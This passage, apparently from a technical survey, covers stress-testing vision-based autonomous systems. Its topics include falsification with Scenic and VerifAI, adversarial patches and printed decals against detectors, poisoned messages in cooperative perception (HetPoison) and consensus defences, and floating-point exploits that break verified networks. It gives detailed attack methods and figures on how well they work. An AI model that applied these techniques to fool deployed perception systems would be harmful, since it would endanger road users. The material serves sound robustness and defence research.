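3. The full system under test interprets the image, decides and steers, and the simulator moves the vehicles and renders the next image.
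4. At the end of the run, a score measures how close the system came to failing.
5. A search algorithm uses the score to propose the next scenario.

Falsification is a search of this kind for one run that violates the system's specification.

A numerical score guides the search even before any run has failed. The lane-keeping car from the earlier example starts 0.3 metres right of centre and must stay within 1 metre of it. In each of three frames, the attacker can shift the car's estimate of its offset by 1.2 metres to the left or right, or leave it unchanged. Only 2 of the 27 sequences push the car out of its lane, so choosing at random would take 13.5 runs on average to find a failure.

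A guided search could score each run by its smallest remaining distance to the limit and choose the attack one frame at a time. Without an attack, the score is 0.7 metres. One shift to the left lowers it to 0.25, two lower it to 0.025, and three lower it to −0.09, which is a failure. This search takes only seven runs.

### Choosing the failure score

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a perception network's accuracy gives limited evidence about the safety of the whole system. *VERIFAI* (2019) says that a formal specification for a perception component is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write. Its toolkit therefore checks a requirement on the whole system's behaviour, such as keeping a minimum distance.

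The usual measures for object detectors can overstate an attack's success. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* points out that they count a pedestrian as missed if no predicted box overlaps the true box by at least half. A detector that splits one pedestrian into several small boxes therefore counts as fooled, although a car would still brake. The paper proposes a stricter measure, under which an attack succeeds only if no predicted box touches the pedestrian. By this measure, the paper's attack succeeded in up to 52% of images on detectors that were not used to develop it.

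The stricter measure can miss dangerous errors. If an attack shrinks the box around the lead vehicle until the vehicle seems 17 metres away instead of 12, the attack counts as unsuccessful because the box still touches the vehicle. A score based on the actual gap between the simulated vehicles would show whether the error led to danger.

### Scenic and VerifAI

*Scenic* (2018) introduced a programming language in which a short program describes a distribution of scenes. A program of about 20 lines can describe bumper-to-bumper traffic, and the software can generate many different traffic jams from it. Programs can also impose constraints on the scene. Later versions let programs describe how agents behave over time, so a program could include a lead vehicle that changes its picture whenever the following car drifts off the attacker's route.

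VerifAI, the toolkit from the 2019 paper, runs the search. According to *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021), it takes the system to test, a model of the environment such as a Scenic program, and one or more performance measures. It draws a scenario, simulates it, scores the run and passes the result to a sampler, which chooses the next scenario.

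*Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) mentions a cross-entropy sampler. Such a sampler might draw 100 gaps between the vehicles, keep the ten with the worst scores and draw the next 100 near those. A multi-armed bandit sampler divides its runs between scenarios that have scored badly and ones it has rarely tested. VerifAI's version favours scenarios that do badly on several measures at once, and takes the priority of those measures into account.

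The main vision experiment with Scenic tested SqueezeDet, a network that detects cars in road images. Researchers used Scenic programs to generate specialised training and test images, and retraining improved the detector more than the best existing method for synthetic data. This experiment used single images, but *Scenic* (2020) also applies the language to a complete closed-loop system.

A search can find only failures that the scenario description allows. If the description gives the lead vehicle a blank rear panel, no sampler will find an attack that uses a display.

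### Training an agent to find likely failures

In adaptive stress testing, a learning agent controls the disturbances at every step of a run. It looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure:

$$\max_{d_1,\dots,d_T} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(d_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in failure,}$$

where $p(d_t)$ is the probability of disturbance $d_t$ in ordinary use. Suppose a car would crash after three successive frames of heavy glare, each with a probability of 0.1, or after a single camera fault with a probability of 0.0001. The glare sequence has a probability of 0.001, ten times that of the fault, so the agent should find the glare.

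*How Do We Fail?* (2022) applies the method to driving perception in simulated bad weather, using laser scanner points instead of camera images. In one example, the disturbances made a vehicle just to the left of the test car appear to be turning right. The prediction software forecast that the vehicle would cross in front of the test car, although it was accelerating straight ahead. Such an error could make the test car brake unnecessarily in traffic. A comparison method found no failure in this scene because it had too many possible disturbances to search. The study disturbed laser scanner measurements, so its results are weak evidence of how well the method would find failures caused by a display.

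The probabilities also mean little for an attacker, which chooses pictures for their effect regardless of how often they occur on the road. To model the lead vehicle as an attacker, engineers can drop the probabilities from the objective and reward the agent only for causing a failure. The agent then learns to attack, as Gleave and colleagues' blocker did.

### Mapping the starting states that lead to failure

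A robot's camera may record hundreds of thousands of values, while a few numbers describe its position and direction. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, therefore search over the robot's states and let a simulator supply the images. For each state $x$, they compute the smallest safety margin the robot will reach if it starts there:

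$$V(x) = \min_{0 \le \tau \le T} \, l\big(x(\tau)\big).$$

Here $l$ is the distance to the nearest unsafe state, with a negative sign inside the unsafe region, and $x(\tau)$ is the state after time $\tau$. The robot fails from every state where $V(x) \le 0$. The calculation works backwards in time on a grid and requires only the controller's action at each grid point, which the researchers find by rendering the image for that point and running the controller on it.

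The test used the aircraft taxiing task from the closed-loop proofs, but with colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. The grid had 101 values each for the distance from the centreline, the position along the runway and the heading, or about 1.03 million points in total.

The researchers repeated the calculation for an imaginary network that always gave the aeroplane's true position. If a state was safe with this network but unsafe with the real one, errors in vision had to be the cause. These states were mainly near the edges of the runway. When the aeroplane was close to an edge and pointed away from the centreline, little of the runway was in view, and the real network's estimate of the aeroplane's position was badly wrong.

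Unlike the proofs over reachable sets, this calculation guarantees nothing about states between the grid points, which were 0.22 metres, 1.5 metres and 0.56 degrees apart. It also needs many more images as state variables are added, about 10.5 billion for five variables at the same resolution. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) replaces the grid calculation with a neural network that learns the unsafe states under different lighting and weather. The study uses the resulting failures to retrain the controller and to train a simple classifier that hands control to a fallback when it recognises a dangerous situation. If that classifier relies on the same camera, an attacker could try to fool it too.

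Engineers could extend the grid method to a display with a fixed set of pictures. For the five pictures that JackZebra stores, they would render each state once with each picture and assume that the attacker always shows the most harmful one. This would cover every order in which the attacker could switch between the five, at least at the grid points, but it would not cover any other picture.

### Attacks on agents that plan with world models

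Some agents choose actions using a world model, a learned network that predicts what will happen after each action. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for attacks on such agents. The attacker can change each pixel value in the images the agent receives by a limited amount, but cannot alter the environment, the rewards or the agent's weights. As in Tekgul and Marchal's attack on Atari-playing agents, the attacker must be able to intercept images between the camera and the network.

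WMAttack chooses among five kinds of attack and their settings. For a new task, it starts with settings that worked on tasks where the agent's internal states behaved similarly. It tries these in short runs, and a language model helps propose new settings based on the results. WMAttack then tests the most promising settings in longer runs.

The researchers measure the harm as the normalised loss of reward:

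$$D = \frac{J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{attacked}}}{|J_{\text{clean}}| + 1},$$

where $J$ is the agent's average score. An agent that scores 99 normally and 9 under attack has a loss of 0.9. The loss can exceed 1 if the attack makes the score negative. The main tests used DreamerV3, an agent that learns from images, on Atari games and on simulated control tasks such as balancing and walking. The comparison methods were random search and a search that learns from its results but does not use experience from other tasks:

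| Tasks | Random search | Feedback only | WMAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games | 0.446 | 0.497 | 1.034 |
| The same games without Private Eye | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| 20 control tasks | 0.352 | 0.319 | 0.682 |

The game Private Eye, with a loss of 7.146, accounts for much of WMAttack's Atari average. Even without that game, WMAttack's average is nearly twice that of either comparison method. WMAttack found the strongest attack on 24 of the 26 games and 18 of the 20 control tasks.

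The comparison still overstates WMAttack's advantage. Its Atari figure comes from the best of six language models, and the other five gave losses between 0.715 and 0.916. It also took 106 minutes on average, while the comparison methods took 73 and 77. In six games, its best attack changed pixels by more than the stated maximum of 20 steps. In a separate test, removing both its main features lowered the loss only from 0.665 to 0.615, so other differences may explain much of its advantage.

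For a tester, the size of the advantage matters more than its source. An engineer who used only random search would have judged these agents to be about half as vulnerable as they were. WMAttack's results are also only a lower limit on the harm, because a better search might find stronger attacks.

### What a clean result supports

If a system passes all $n$ independent test runs, the upper bound on its failure rate at confidence level $1-\alpha$ is

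$$p_{\max} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

This formula gives the earlier bound of about 1% for about 300 clean runs at 95% confidence. To show a failure rate below one in a million, testers would need about three million clean runs. At 30 seconds per run, that is nearly three years of simulated driving.

The 1% bound assumes that testers drew every run at random from one fixed distribution of scenarios, with the same attacker and software version. A guided search moves away from that distribution, so 300 runs without a failure from VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler do not support the bound. Testers also have to restart the count after a software update.

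As with the road tests, even a valid bound does not limit what the best attack can do. If a simulated lead vehicle picks one of 1,000 pictures at random in each run, and only one of them makes the car crash, the chance of seeing no crash in 300 runs is $0.999^{300}$, or about 74%, but an attacker who knows which picture it is can cause a crash every time.

A search may also find no failures because the search itself is faulty. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed patterns for car roofs to fool networks that look down from a drone. In simulation, their attack on one network succeeded only 0.5% of the time, barely more than the 0.3% for an ordinary decal. They found that the optimisation had gone wrong, and after they corrected it, the attack succeeded 5.9% of the time. If they hadn't checked, they could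 have wrongly concluded that the network was robust.

Their study also shows that the success rate depends heavily on which attacker the tests include. One printable design for all vehicles and viewpoints succeeded on 41.7% of 24 simulated images, while designs made separately for each image succeeded on all of them. The researchers regard the second result as an upper limit, not a realistic attack, because they tested each design on the image it was made for. A printed decal has to work from every viewpoint, but a display can change its picture as the view changes, so tests with one fixed pattern could badly underestimate an attacker who uses a display.

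### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Importance sampling makes rare conditions more common in the tests and then corrects for having done so. With $p(s)$ for the probability of scenario $s$ in ordinary traffic and $q(s)$ for its probability in the tests, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}] \; \frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}.$$

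Suppose a car fails only when the sun is low and the road is wet, which happens in 0.1% of drives, and that it fails in one in ten of those drives. The true failure rate is 0.01%. In 1,000 ordinary test runs, testers would see these conditions about once and probably record no failure. If they simulate these conditions in half the runs, they see about 50 failures. They weight each failure by $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, so the estimate is $50 \times 0.002/1000$, or 0.01%, with a standard error of about 14% of that value.

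The method works here because the testers already suspected low sun and wet roads. If the test distribution never includes some condition, the estimate leaves out every failure that condition causes. If it includes the condition very rarely, one failure can get such a large weight that the estimate becomes unreliable. The calculation also needs the right traffic probabilities. The estimate can be seriously misleading about the risk from an attacker, because a picture that almost never appears in ordinary traffic gets almost no weight, even though a hostile driver could show it at any time.

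Bayesian safety validation builds a statistical model that predicts the chance of failure in untested scenarios and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Testers next run the scenario that should be most informative, often one near the suspected boundary between safe and unsafe scenarios. For example, if the car fails at a gap of 6 metres and is safe at 12, the next run might use 9 metres. Halving the interval seven times would locate the boundary to within 5 centimetres. If the model is right, testers can then calculate the failure rate from how often traffic produces gaps shorter than the boundary.

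This saves many runs because the model assumes that similar scenarios have similar results. This assumption is reasonable for braking distances but much less so for pictures, where a change people can hardly see may reverse a network's output. The car might also fail at exactly 15 metres with one particular picture, within a range the model predicts is safe. A 60 by 60 display adds 10,800 variables, far too many to explore in a few hundred runs.

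### From digital patches to printed ones

All these estimates also depend on how closely the simulated image matches what a camera would record. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compare patches pasted into aerial photographs with printed ones on and around real cars. They knew the detector's weights and designed the patches to lower its confidence that a vehicle was present. One patch was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof, and the other was three 3.2-metre strips around the car.

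| Patch and viewpoint | Fall in confidence, digital | Fall in confidence, printed |
|---|---|---|
| Roof sheet, street, about 40 metres up | 73% | 66–80% |
| Strips around the car, street, about 40 metres up | 86% | 25–57% |
| Roof sheet, car park, about 60 metres up | – | 25–79% |

On the street, the printed roof sheet kept most of its effect, while the strips lost a large part of theirs. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes in viewpoint shift the strips relative to the car, whereas the roof sheet moves with it. The digital and printed figures use different formulas, so small differences between them mean little. Whether the ranking changed also depends on the measure. In digital form, the roof sheet cut the detector's average precision from 56.2% to 6.0% and the strips cut it to 7.5%, so by this measure the roof sheet was slightly stronger even before printing.

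Lighting had no consistent effect. In one set of street measurements, the roof sheet lowered confidence by 75% in both sun and shade. In the other, it lowered confidence by about 72% in sun and 80% in shade.

It is also unclear how much of the printed pattern's effect came from its computed design. A random pattern on the roof lowered confidence by 29% in the digital test, but the physical results don't include a random pattern for comparison. The caption of the table with these results credits a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may not be new.

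Shrestha and colleagues compared each optimised attack pattern with an ordinary decal of the same size. For the four detectors in their simulation, the optimised patterns succeeded in 2.9% to 6.8% of cases and the ordinary decal in 1.1% to 4.9%. Much of the apparent effect therefore came from having any decal on the roof. Networks that label every pixel were more vulnerable in some cases. One failed 76.8% of the time with the optimised pattern and 17.3% with the ordinary decal.

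The researchers printed and scanned 216 colours to find out what their printer could reproduce. The printed colours were about 46% less vivid than the requested ones. Limiting the design to printable colours made the attack stronger against three of the six pixel-labelling networks trained on the simulated images.

In simulation, distance and viewing angle affected the attack's success much more than light did. Against one pixel-labelling network, with the camera almost directly overhead, the attack succeeded 69.1% of the time from 19–30 metres and 3.6% of the time from 50–63 metres. Across all heights, the success rate fell from 28.9% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. The success rate was 17.4% in the morning, 11.8% at midday and 10.8% in the evening.

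For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that matched the simulated heights. In the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range, the detector found the vehicle every time, with and without the decal. The 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate in these pairs is 13.3%, which is above the simulated rate of 12.1%, so the test doesn't show that printing weakened the attack. The attack's only success came at a distance closer than the simulated range.

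The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If photographs from the same position always gave the same result, the 21 pairs would amount to seven independent tests, and the upper bound would be about 35%. The researchers also point out that tests on model vehicles photographed indoors and on a driveway cannot show how the results would differ for full-size vehicles seen from a real drone.

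The decal's weak results from high up are little evidence that the following car is safe. With the simulated drone's camera, a decal two metres wide would appear about 71 pixels wide from 20 metres and 24 pixels wide from 60 metres. The display on the lead vehicle appears 60 pixels wide, which is in the range where the simulated decal worked best.

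## Teams of agents that share perception with a compromised member

An attacker who uses a display, a decal or a patterned shirt has to appear in the victim's camera image. If vehicles or drones share what they perceive, a compromised team member can send false data instead. It can do this from around the corner, and nothing in the victim's own image would look unusual.

### What team members share

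In cooperative perception, agents combine their sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. Suppose a van hides a pedestrian from the car behind it, but an oncoming car has a clear view. The oncoming car could send its camera image, a list of the objects it has detected, or features, which are the numbers its perception network computes on the way from image to detections. Many systems share features because they compress well and keep context that a list of objects leaves out.

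The features usually form a grid seen from above, in which each cell describes a small area of road. The receiver aligns the grids with its own position, fuses them (for example, by averaging), and runs the last layers of its network on the result.

Fusing features lets an attacker interfere even with objects that the victim sees for itself. Suppose a value of 4 in a cell indicates a vehicle, and the network reports one if the average of the agents' values exceeds 1. If the victim's own value is 4 and its only teammate sends −4, the average is 0 and the network misses the vehicle. If four honest teammates also see the vehicle and send 4, the average is about 2.7 even with the attacker's −4, and the network still reports the vehicle.

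The attack set must include every message the compromised member can send, as well as every image it can cause. No fusion method can recover a pedestrian whom only the attacker sees, because the attacker can leave the pedestrian out of its messages. A more realistic goal is for the victim never to perceive less with its team than it would alone.

### The first attacks on learned messages

*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested two kinds of team. One imitated a fleet of drones photographing objects on a table from different sides, and the other was a group of vehicles with laser scanners. The attacker knew the network's weights and could change each feature value by at most 0.1. Random changes of that size had no effect.

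In a team of two vehicles, the attack cut average precision, a measure that combines missed and false detections, from 82.2% to 7.6%. In a team of six, average precision fell only from 92.9% to 76.2%, because accurate messages from the other vehicles diluted the false one. Three attackers among the six lowered it to 51.6% when they worked separately and to 35.1% when they coordinated. Using the median instead of the mean inside the fusion network raised average precision to 86.3% with six vehicles and one attacker, but lowered it by about two percentage points when there was no attack.

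An attacker without the weights did much worse. Tu and colleagues prepared an attack on a second network trained for the same task, and using it against the two-vehicle team lowered the team's precision by less than one point. Two such networks can encode the same scene in quite different numbers. When the attacker intercepted the team's messages and trained its own network to produce similar ones, precision fell to about 72%.

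Training on attacked messages almost completely restored the performance of a four-vehicle team against the same attack. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) found that this protection does not always extend to other attacks. A detector trained against one attack had an average precision of 75.6% under that attack but 43.2% under a different one, which is lower than the 64.1% achieved by a vehicle that ignored its teammates.

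### Teams with different sensors

In these experiments, every member of a team ran the same network. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied teams that mix cameras and different laser scanners, where a learned module translates the messages before fusion. The attacker has compromised an authenticated member's software or communication link, so signing messages does not stop it. It tries to make the victim miss real objects and has to prepare each message within 100 milliseconds.

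The study limits the change $\delta_i$ to each value in the message by

$$|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \cdot \max\big(|f_i|,\ \bar f\,\big),$$

where $f_i$ is the victim's own feature value at that point and $\bar f$ is the average size of all its values. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1, the average is 0.2 and the victim's value is 4 where it sees a vehicle. The attacker can then change its message by 4 at that point, but by only 0.2 over empty road. This budget is generous. Random noise within it lowered average precision by 12 points on one system and 18 on another. It is also a modelling choice, since a compromised member could send any numbers it liked.

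Earlier attacks run a new search for every frame. The strongest version in the study took 500 steps per frame, using the victim's network and the true positions of the objects. Wang and colleagues instead train a generator network in advance, which they call HetPoison. It turns the messages the attacker can observe into a false message in about 2 milliseconds. The search took between 2.3 and 28.6 seconds on the same embedded computer. The table gives average precision on simulated driving data with $\varepsilon = 1$:

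| Victim system | How it makes messages compatible | No attack | Search per frame | HetPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | Trains each sender to use a shared format | 86.6% | 27.7% | 20.0% |
| STAMP | Converts to and from a common format | 89.9% | 13.6% | 6.3% |
| CodeFilling | Sends entries from a shared codebook | 87.6% | 80.0% | 70.9% |
| GenComm | Rebuilds features from a short message | 88.0% | 36.9% | 76.8% |
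| UniTrans | Uses one translator for all pairs | 88.2% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

HetPoison beat the much slower search on the first three systems. On those systems, the search gets useful information about less than 1% of the values in the message, those directly at the objects. It suppresses the detection in those cells, but neighbouring cells still indicate the object, whereas HetPoison's generator changes the whole neighbourhood. The search was stronger on GenComm and UniTrans, but it overtook HetPoison only after taking at least 13 times as long as the deadline allowed.

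HetPoison also removed 39% (on HEAL) and 51% (on STAMP) of the objects that only the victim's own sensor could see. On recordings from real vehicles and roadside units, it cut HEAL's average precision from 74.4% to 29.0%. With the attacker's message replaced by zeros, precision was 74.3%, so the victim gained almost nothing from listening to this teammate even without an attack.

The attack is less practical than its speed suggests. The results in the table come from a generator trained on an exact copy of the victim's network. Generators trained on HEAL worked almost as well on STAMP, and vice versa, but those trained on other systems had little effect on CodeFilling, whose average precision stayed at about 85%. The paper also argues that HetPoison does close to the most damage possible through CodeFilling's messages, because an attack free to swap any codebook entries only lowered average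 precision to 68.6%. But the paper's own results contradict this, since HetPoison lowered it to 64.6% with a larger budget.

### Checking teammates by consensus

ROBOSAC, the defence that Li and colleagues propose, does not need to know how the attack works. In each frame, the victim proceeds as follows:

1. Detect objects from its own sensor data alone.
2. Pick a random subset of teammates and fuse their messages with its own data.
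3. Match the boxes from the two results and measure how much they differ.
4. Accept the fused result if the difference is below a threshold. Otherwise try another subset.
5. If no subset agrees before the permitted number of draws runs out, use its own detections.

Suppose one of five teammates is malicious and each subset has three members. There are ten possible subsets, and four of them leave out the attacker, so a draw is clean with probability 0.4. The chance that ten independent draws include at least one clean subset is

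$$1 - 0.6^{10} \approx 99.4\%.$$

Li and colleagues use a simpler formula, in which each place in the subset has an independent 80% chance of going to an honest teammate. The chance of drawing a clean subset, one without the attacker, is then $0.8^3 = 0.512$, and they conclude that seven draws are enough for a 99% chance of getting at least one. For a team this small, seven independent draws actually give 97.2%. The victim could do better by never repeating a subset. Only six of the ten possible subsets contain the attacker, so seven different subsets always include a clean one.

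Time limits the number of draws. In the paper's tests, the victim needed 17 milliseconds for its own detections and 27 for each fused result, so ten draws would take 287 milliseconds. A 100-millisecond deadline leaves time for three draws, which have a 78% chance of including a clean subset. The measured success rate with three draws was 77%.

The main tests used 100 frames of one scene with six vehicles. The attack cut average precision to 39.7%, below the 63.5% the victim achieved alone. ROBOSAC with up to seven draws raised it to 77.3%, close to the 78.0% achieved with three teammates known to be honest. If the team stays the same, the victim can save time by finding a group it trusts in the first few frames and then skipping the checks, but an attacker could behave honestly until the checks stop.

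### Why agreement is not proof

The 99.4% is the chance that ROBOSAC draws at least one subset without the attacker. But ROBOSAC accepts the first subset that agrees with the victim's own view, and that subset may contain the attacker.

Agreement is also weakest as evidence where the victim most needs its teammates. If the attacker erases the pedestrian behind the van, the fused result doesn't conflict with the victim's own view, because the pedestrian was never in that view. Wang and colleagues measured this by running ROBOSAC against HetPoison. The figures are the share of objects the attack removed, out of those detected without it:

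| System | All objects, no defence | All objects, ROBOSAC | Objects only teammates see, no defence | Objects only teammates see, ROBOSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | 75.6% | 26.2% | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| STAMP | 91.2% | 15.4% | 88.0% | 97.8% |

A stricter threshold would not help, because it would make the victim reject the most useful messages. Honest teammates are supposed to add objects that the victim can't see. The threshold also has to tolerate small differences between honest results, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a future attack might cause dangerous errors subtle enough to pass.

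The victim's own view may also be wrong. If the lead vehicle's display hides that vehicle from the victim's camera, honest teammates will report a vehicle that the victim does not see. The more their reports change the fused result, the more likely the victim is to reject them and rely on its own incorrect view.

LUCIA, another defence in the comparison, gives less weight to messages with unusual feature values. It reduced the share of objects visible only to teammates that the attack removed to 69.1% on HEAL and 66.3% on STAMP, but increased false detections. HetPoison's training rewards messages that resemble normal ones. With LUCIA in place on STAMP, the attack removed 32.5% of all objects when trained this way but only 2.0% without that reward, so a test against the simpler attack would have made LUCIA look almost completely effective.

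### Certified actions for every member

None of these defences provides a certificate. Researchers who seek guarantees for teams usually start from each agent's observation, a list of numbers, and ask whether its action can change. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adapts randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an input, to agents that have learned to act together. The vote is over actions instead of classes. In a given state, agent $n$ keeps its action for every change to its observation with a Euclidean size of up to $d_n$. The radius for the whole team is that of its least robust member:

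$$D = \min\{d_1, d_2, \dots, d_N\}.$$

If three drones have radii of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the team's radius is 0.1. This figure is right if the attacker can choose which drone to attack, but too cautious if it can reach only the first drone.

A false message can easily exceed such a radius. If an attacker changes 10,000 feature values by 0.1 each, the limit Tu and colleagues set for every value, the change has a Euclidean norm of 10. The confidence levels also have to cover the whole team. If each of ten agents has a certificate with a 0.1% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 1% in every state. The certificate shows that the actions stay the same, so it protects the team only if those actions were already safe.

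### Model checking a team under attack

*Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for calculating the probability that a whole team fails over time. Starting from the initial state, the tool takes each agent's observation, applies an attack, optionally passes the result through a denoiser (a network trained to undo the attack), and feeds it to the agent's network, which outputs an action. The tool then adds the states these actions can lead to and repeats the process. This produces a Markov chain containing only states the trained team can reach, and a standard model checker can analyse the chain.

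This saves a great deal of work. In a factory with four machines, each controlled by its own agent, the full model has 10.3 million states and about 2 billion transitions, and a standard tool ran out of memory. The team could reach only 11,629 of those states, and calculating the probability that it finished its jobs took about 2 hours and 20 minutes. The attack moved every number in each agent's observation by 0.1 in the direction most likely to mislead its network. The probabilities of failure were:

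| Failure | No attack | Attack | Denoiser, no attack | Denoiser and attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory leaves jobs unfinished | 42% | 44% | 42% | 42% |
| Two machines work on the same job | 22% | 26% | 22% | 22% |
| Factory runs out of money | 0.4% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Not all trains arrive | 1% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Diners clash over a fork or starve | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row shows a textbook problem in which neighbours at a table share forks. The denoiser made this team fail every time, even without an attack. Engineers would miss this defect if they tested the defence only on how well it cleans up observations.

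The other rows make denoising look easier than it is. By the paper's definitions, every observed number is a whole number, so rounding to the nearest one would undo any change of 0.1. Attacked camera images can't be restored this way. The probabilities apply only to this attack. The method handled up to 18 agents in the fork problem, where it has to consider $2^{18}$ (about 262,000) joint actions in each state. With 19 agents, the model was too large for the software to read.

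### When one drone misjudges its position

A member that isn't hostile can still mislead its team if an attacker fools its camera. In *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception* (Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani, 2025), two small drones fly in formation near a ground robot. Each drone detects the ground robot, estimates its own position from the bounding box around the robot, and sends that estimate to the other drone over Wi-Fi. If one drone's estimate is half a metre too far to the right, the pair will settle into a formation that is half a metre wrong, even though the positions they exchange look perfect.

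Each drone uses a Kalman filter, which predicts its position from its velocity and corrects the prediction whenever the camera provides a measurement. An attack can add false measurements, or remove real ones by making the network misclassify the ground robot. The researchers score how much the remaining measurements reveal about the drone's state, from 0 to 1, where 1 means none are missing. Their approximate formula gives a score of about 0.16 after 100 frames (3.5 seconds) without a position measurement.

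They flew 16 experiments in which only the second drone was under attack. The error below is the typical difference between the intended and estimated relative positions, and the uncertainty is the filter's own measure, added up over 1,000 steps:

| Interference | Error | Filter's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 m | 41 |
| 80% of measurements missing | 0.10 m | 232 |
| 80% missing, in longer gaps | 0.12 m | 586 |
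| 95% missing | 0.62 m | 1,985 |
| Ten false boxes, 15% off | 0.12 m | 40 |
| Ten false boxes, 45% off | 0.25 m | 46 |

The filter tolerates missing measurements until almost all are gone, and the controller could use the filter's rising uncertainty as a signal to slow down. False boxes are more dangerous because they can increase the error with little change in the filter's uncertainty. Boxes that were 45% off quadrupled it. The paper's notation indicates that this error was calculated from estimated positions, so the true error in the formation may have been larger.

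Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani inserted the missed detections and false boxes by hand, without attacking any images. The results therefore don't depend on a particular attack, but they also don't show how often a real attacker could cause such errors. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani ran one flight per setting and took velocities from a motion-capture system instead of onboard sensors. They leave a theoretical guarantee on the filter's performance as an open problem.

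### Teams trained to stay within safety limits

Some teams learn to do their task while keeping a safety cost, such as the number of near-collisions, below a set limit. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) show in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this training does not make a team safe from attack. Their attacker knows the agents' algorithms and the full state of the environment, and can slightly change the observations of a few randomly chosen agents.

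The attack first looks for the combination of actions by these agents that would raise the safety cost most, even if the others respond as helpfully as they can. It then alters the observations to cause those actions. Choosing the actions jointly matters because harm can depend on the combination. For example, two drones flying 1 metre apart still miss each other if one drifts 0.6 metres towards the other, but they collide if both do.

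Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the added safety cost that grows in proportion to the size of the changes and to the square of the number of compromised agents. The actual harm may grow more slowly, but the result suggests that a defender should prioritize limiting how many agents an attacker can compromise.

In experiments on several simulated tasks, the attack raised safety costs substantially more than earlier attacks did, but the teams performed their tasks about as well as before. An operator who monitored only task performance could therefore miss the attack.

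## What a robustness guarantee covers and what it leaves out

Developers often summarise the evidence for a perception network in one sentence, such as "this network is certified on 60% of test images at ε = 1/255". This claim is precise but covers less than it seems to.

### Reading the 60%

The guarantee covers 60 of every 100 images in one fixed test set. For each of these images, the network gives the class that a person assigned, and a verifier has proved that it would still do so if every colour value changed by at most one step on the scale of 0 to 255.

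One network that Ladner and colleagues describe comes close to this. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 60.28% at 2/255, and the same proofs hold at 1/255 because the larger set contains the smaller one. The 10,000 test images divide as follows:

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Correct and certified | 6,028 |
| Correct, but the verifier ran out of time | 1,433 |
| Correct, but a change of at most two steps makes the network wrong | 1,076 |
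| Wrong without any change | 1,463 |

The third figure is the remainder after subtracting the others, assuming that the verifier timed out only on correctly classified images. The share of images that withstand every two-step change is therefore between 60.28% and 74.61%. A faster verifier could raise the certified accuracy without any change to the network.

For 25.39% of the test images, the network is either wrong already or becomes wrong after a tiny change. If an attacker can wait through ten unrelated images like these, the chance that at least one will work is $1 - 0.7461^{10}$, or about 95%. An attacker who can choose freely among the test images always finds one, so the 60% is not the chance of surviving an attack. Successive video frames resemble each other, so ten frames give the attacker fewer chances than ten unrelated images, but a long drive has many more than ten frames.

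The claim also covers only the test images. CIFAR-10 consists of small pictures of animals and vehicles, so the 60% figure doesn't estimate the certified share of frames from a car's camera. If the test images were a random sample of those frames, the share for all of them would probably be within one percentage point of 60%.

A robustness proof covers only the kinds of image change it specifies, and some changes that look harmless fall outside them. If the camera turns enough to shift the image by one pixel, values along the edge between a black bumper and a white wall can change by 255 steps. Later frames, and how the controller uses the network's output, need separate proofs.

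A certified answer can still be wrong. A network that outputs "clear road" for every image is perfectly robust. Certified accuracy catches this failure because it also compares the answers with labels, but the labels can be wrong too. If a person labelled a van as a lorry, the certified answer "lorry" counts as correct. On the road there are no labels, so a certificate computed there shows only that the answer is stable.

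### Exact arithmetic and rounded arithmetic

Most proofs assume that the network uses exact arithmetic, but computers round. The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$. Calculated from left to right, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ therefore gives 0, while $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such differences to break proofs. They began with images for which a complete verifier, MIPVerify, had proved a network robust, and proceeded in three steps:

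1. Darken the image until the verifier can only just prove robustness.
2. Find the image in the verified set with the smallest margin.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 to its pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, until the network's answer flips.

They tested 32 images from each of two datasets with five ways of computing the network's convolutional layers, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of these, they found an image inside the verified set that the network misclassified. One fast convolution method, which rounds more coarsely, accounted for 32 of the 82.

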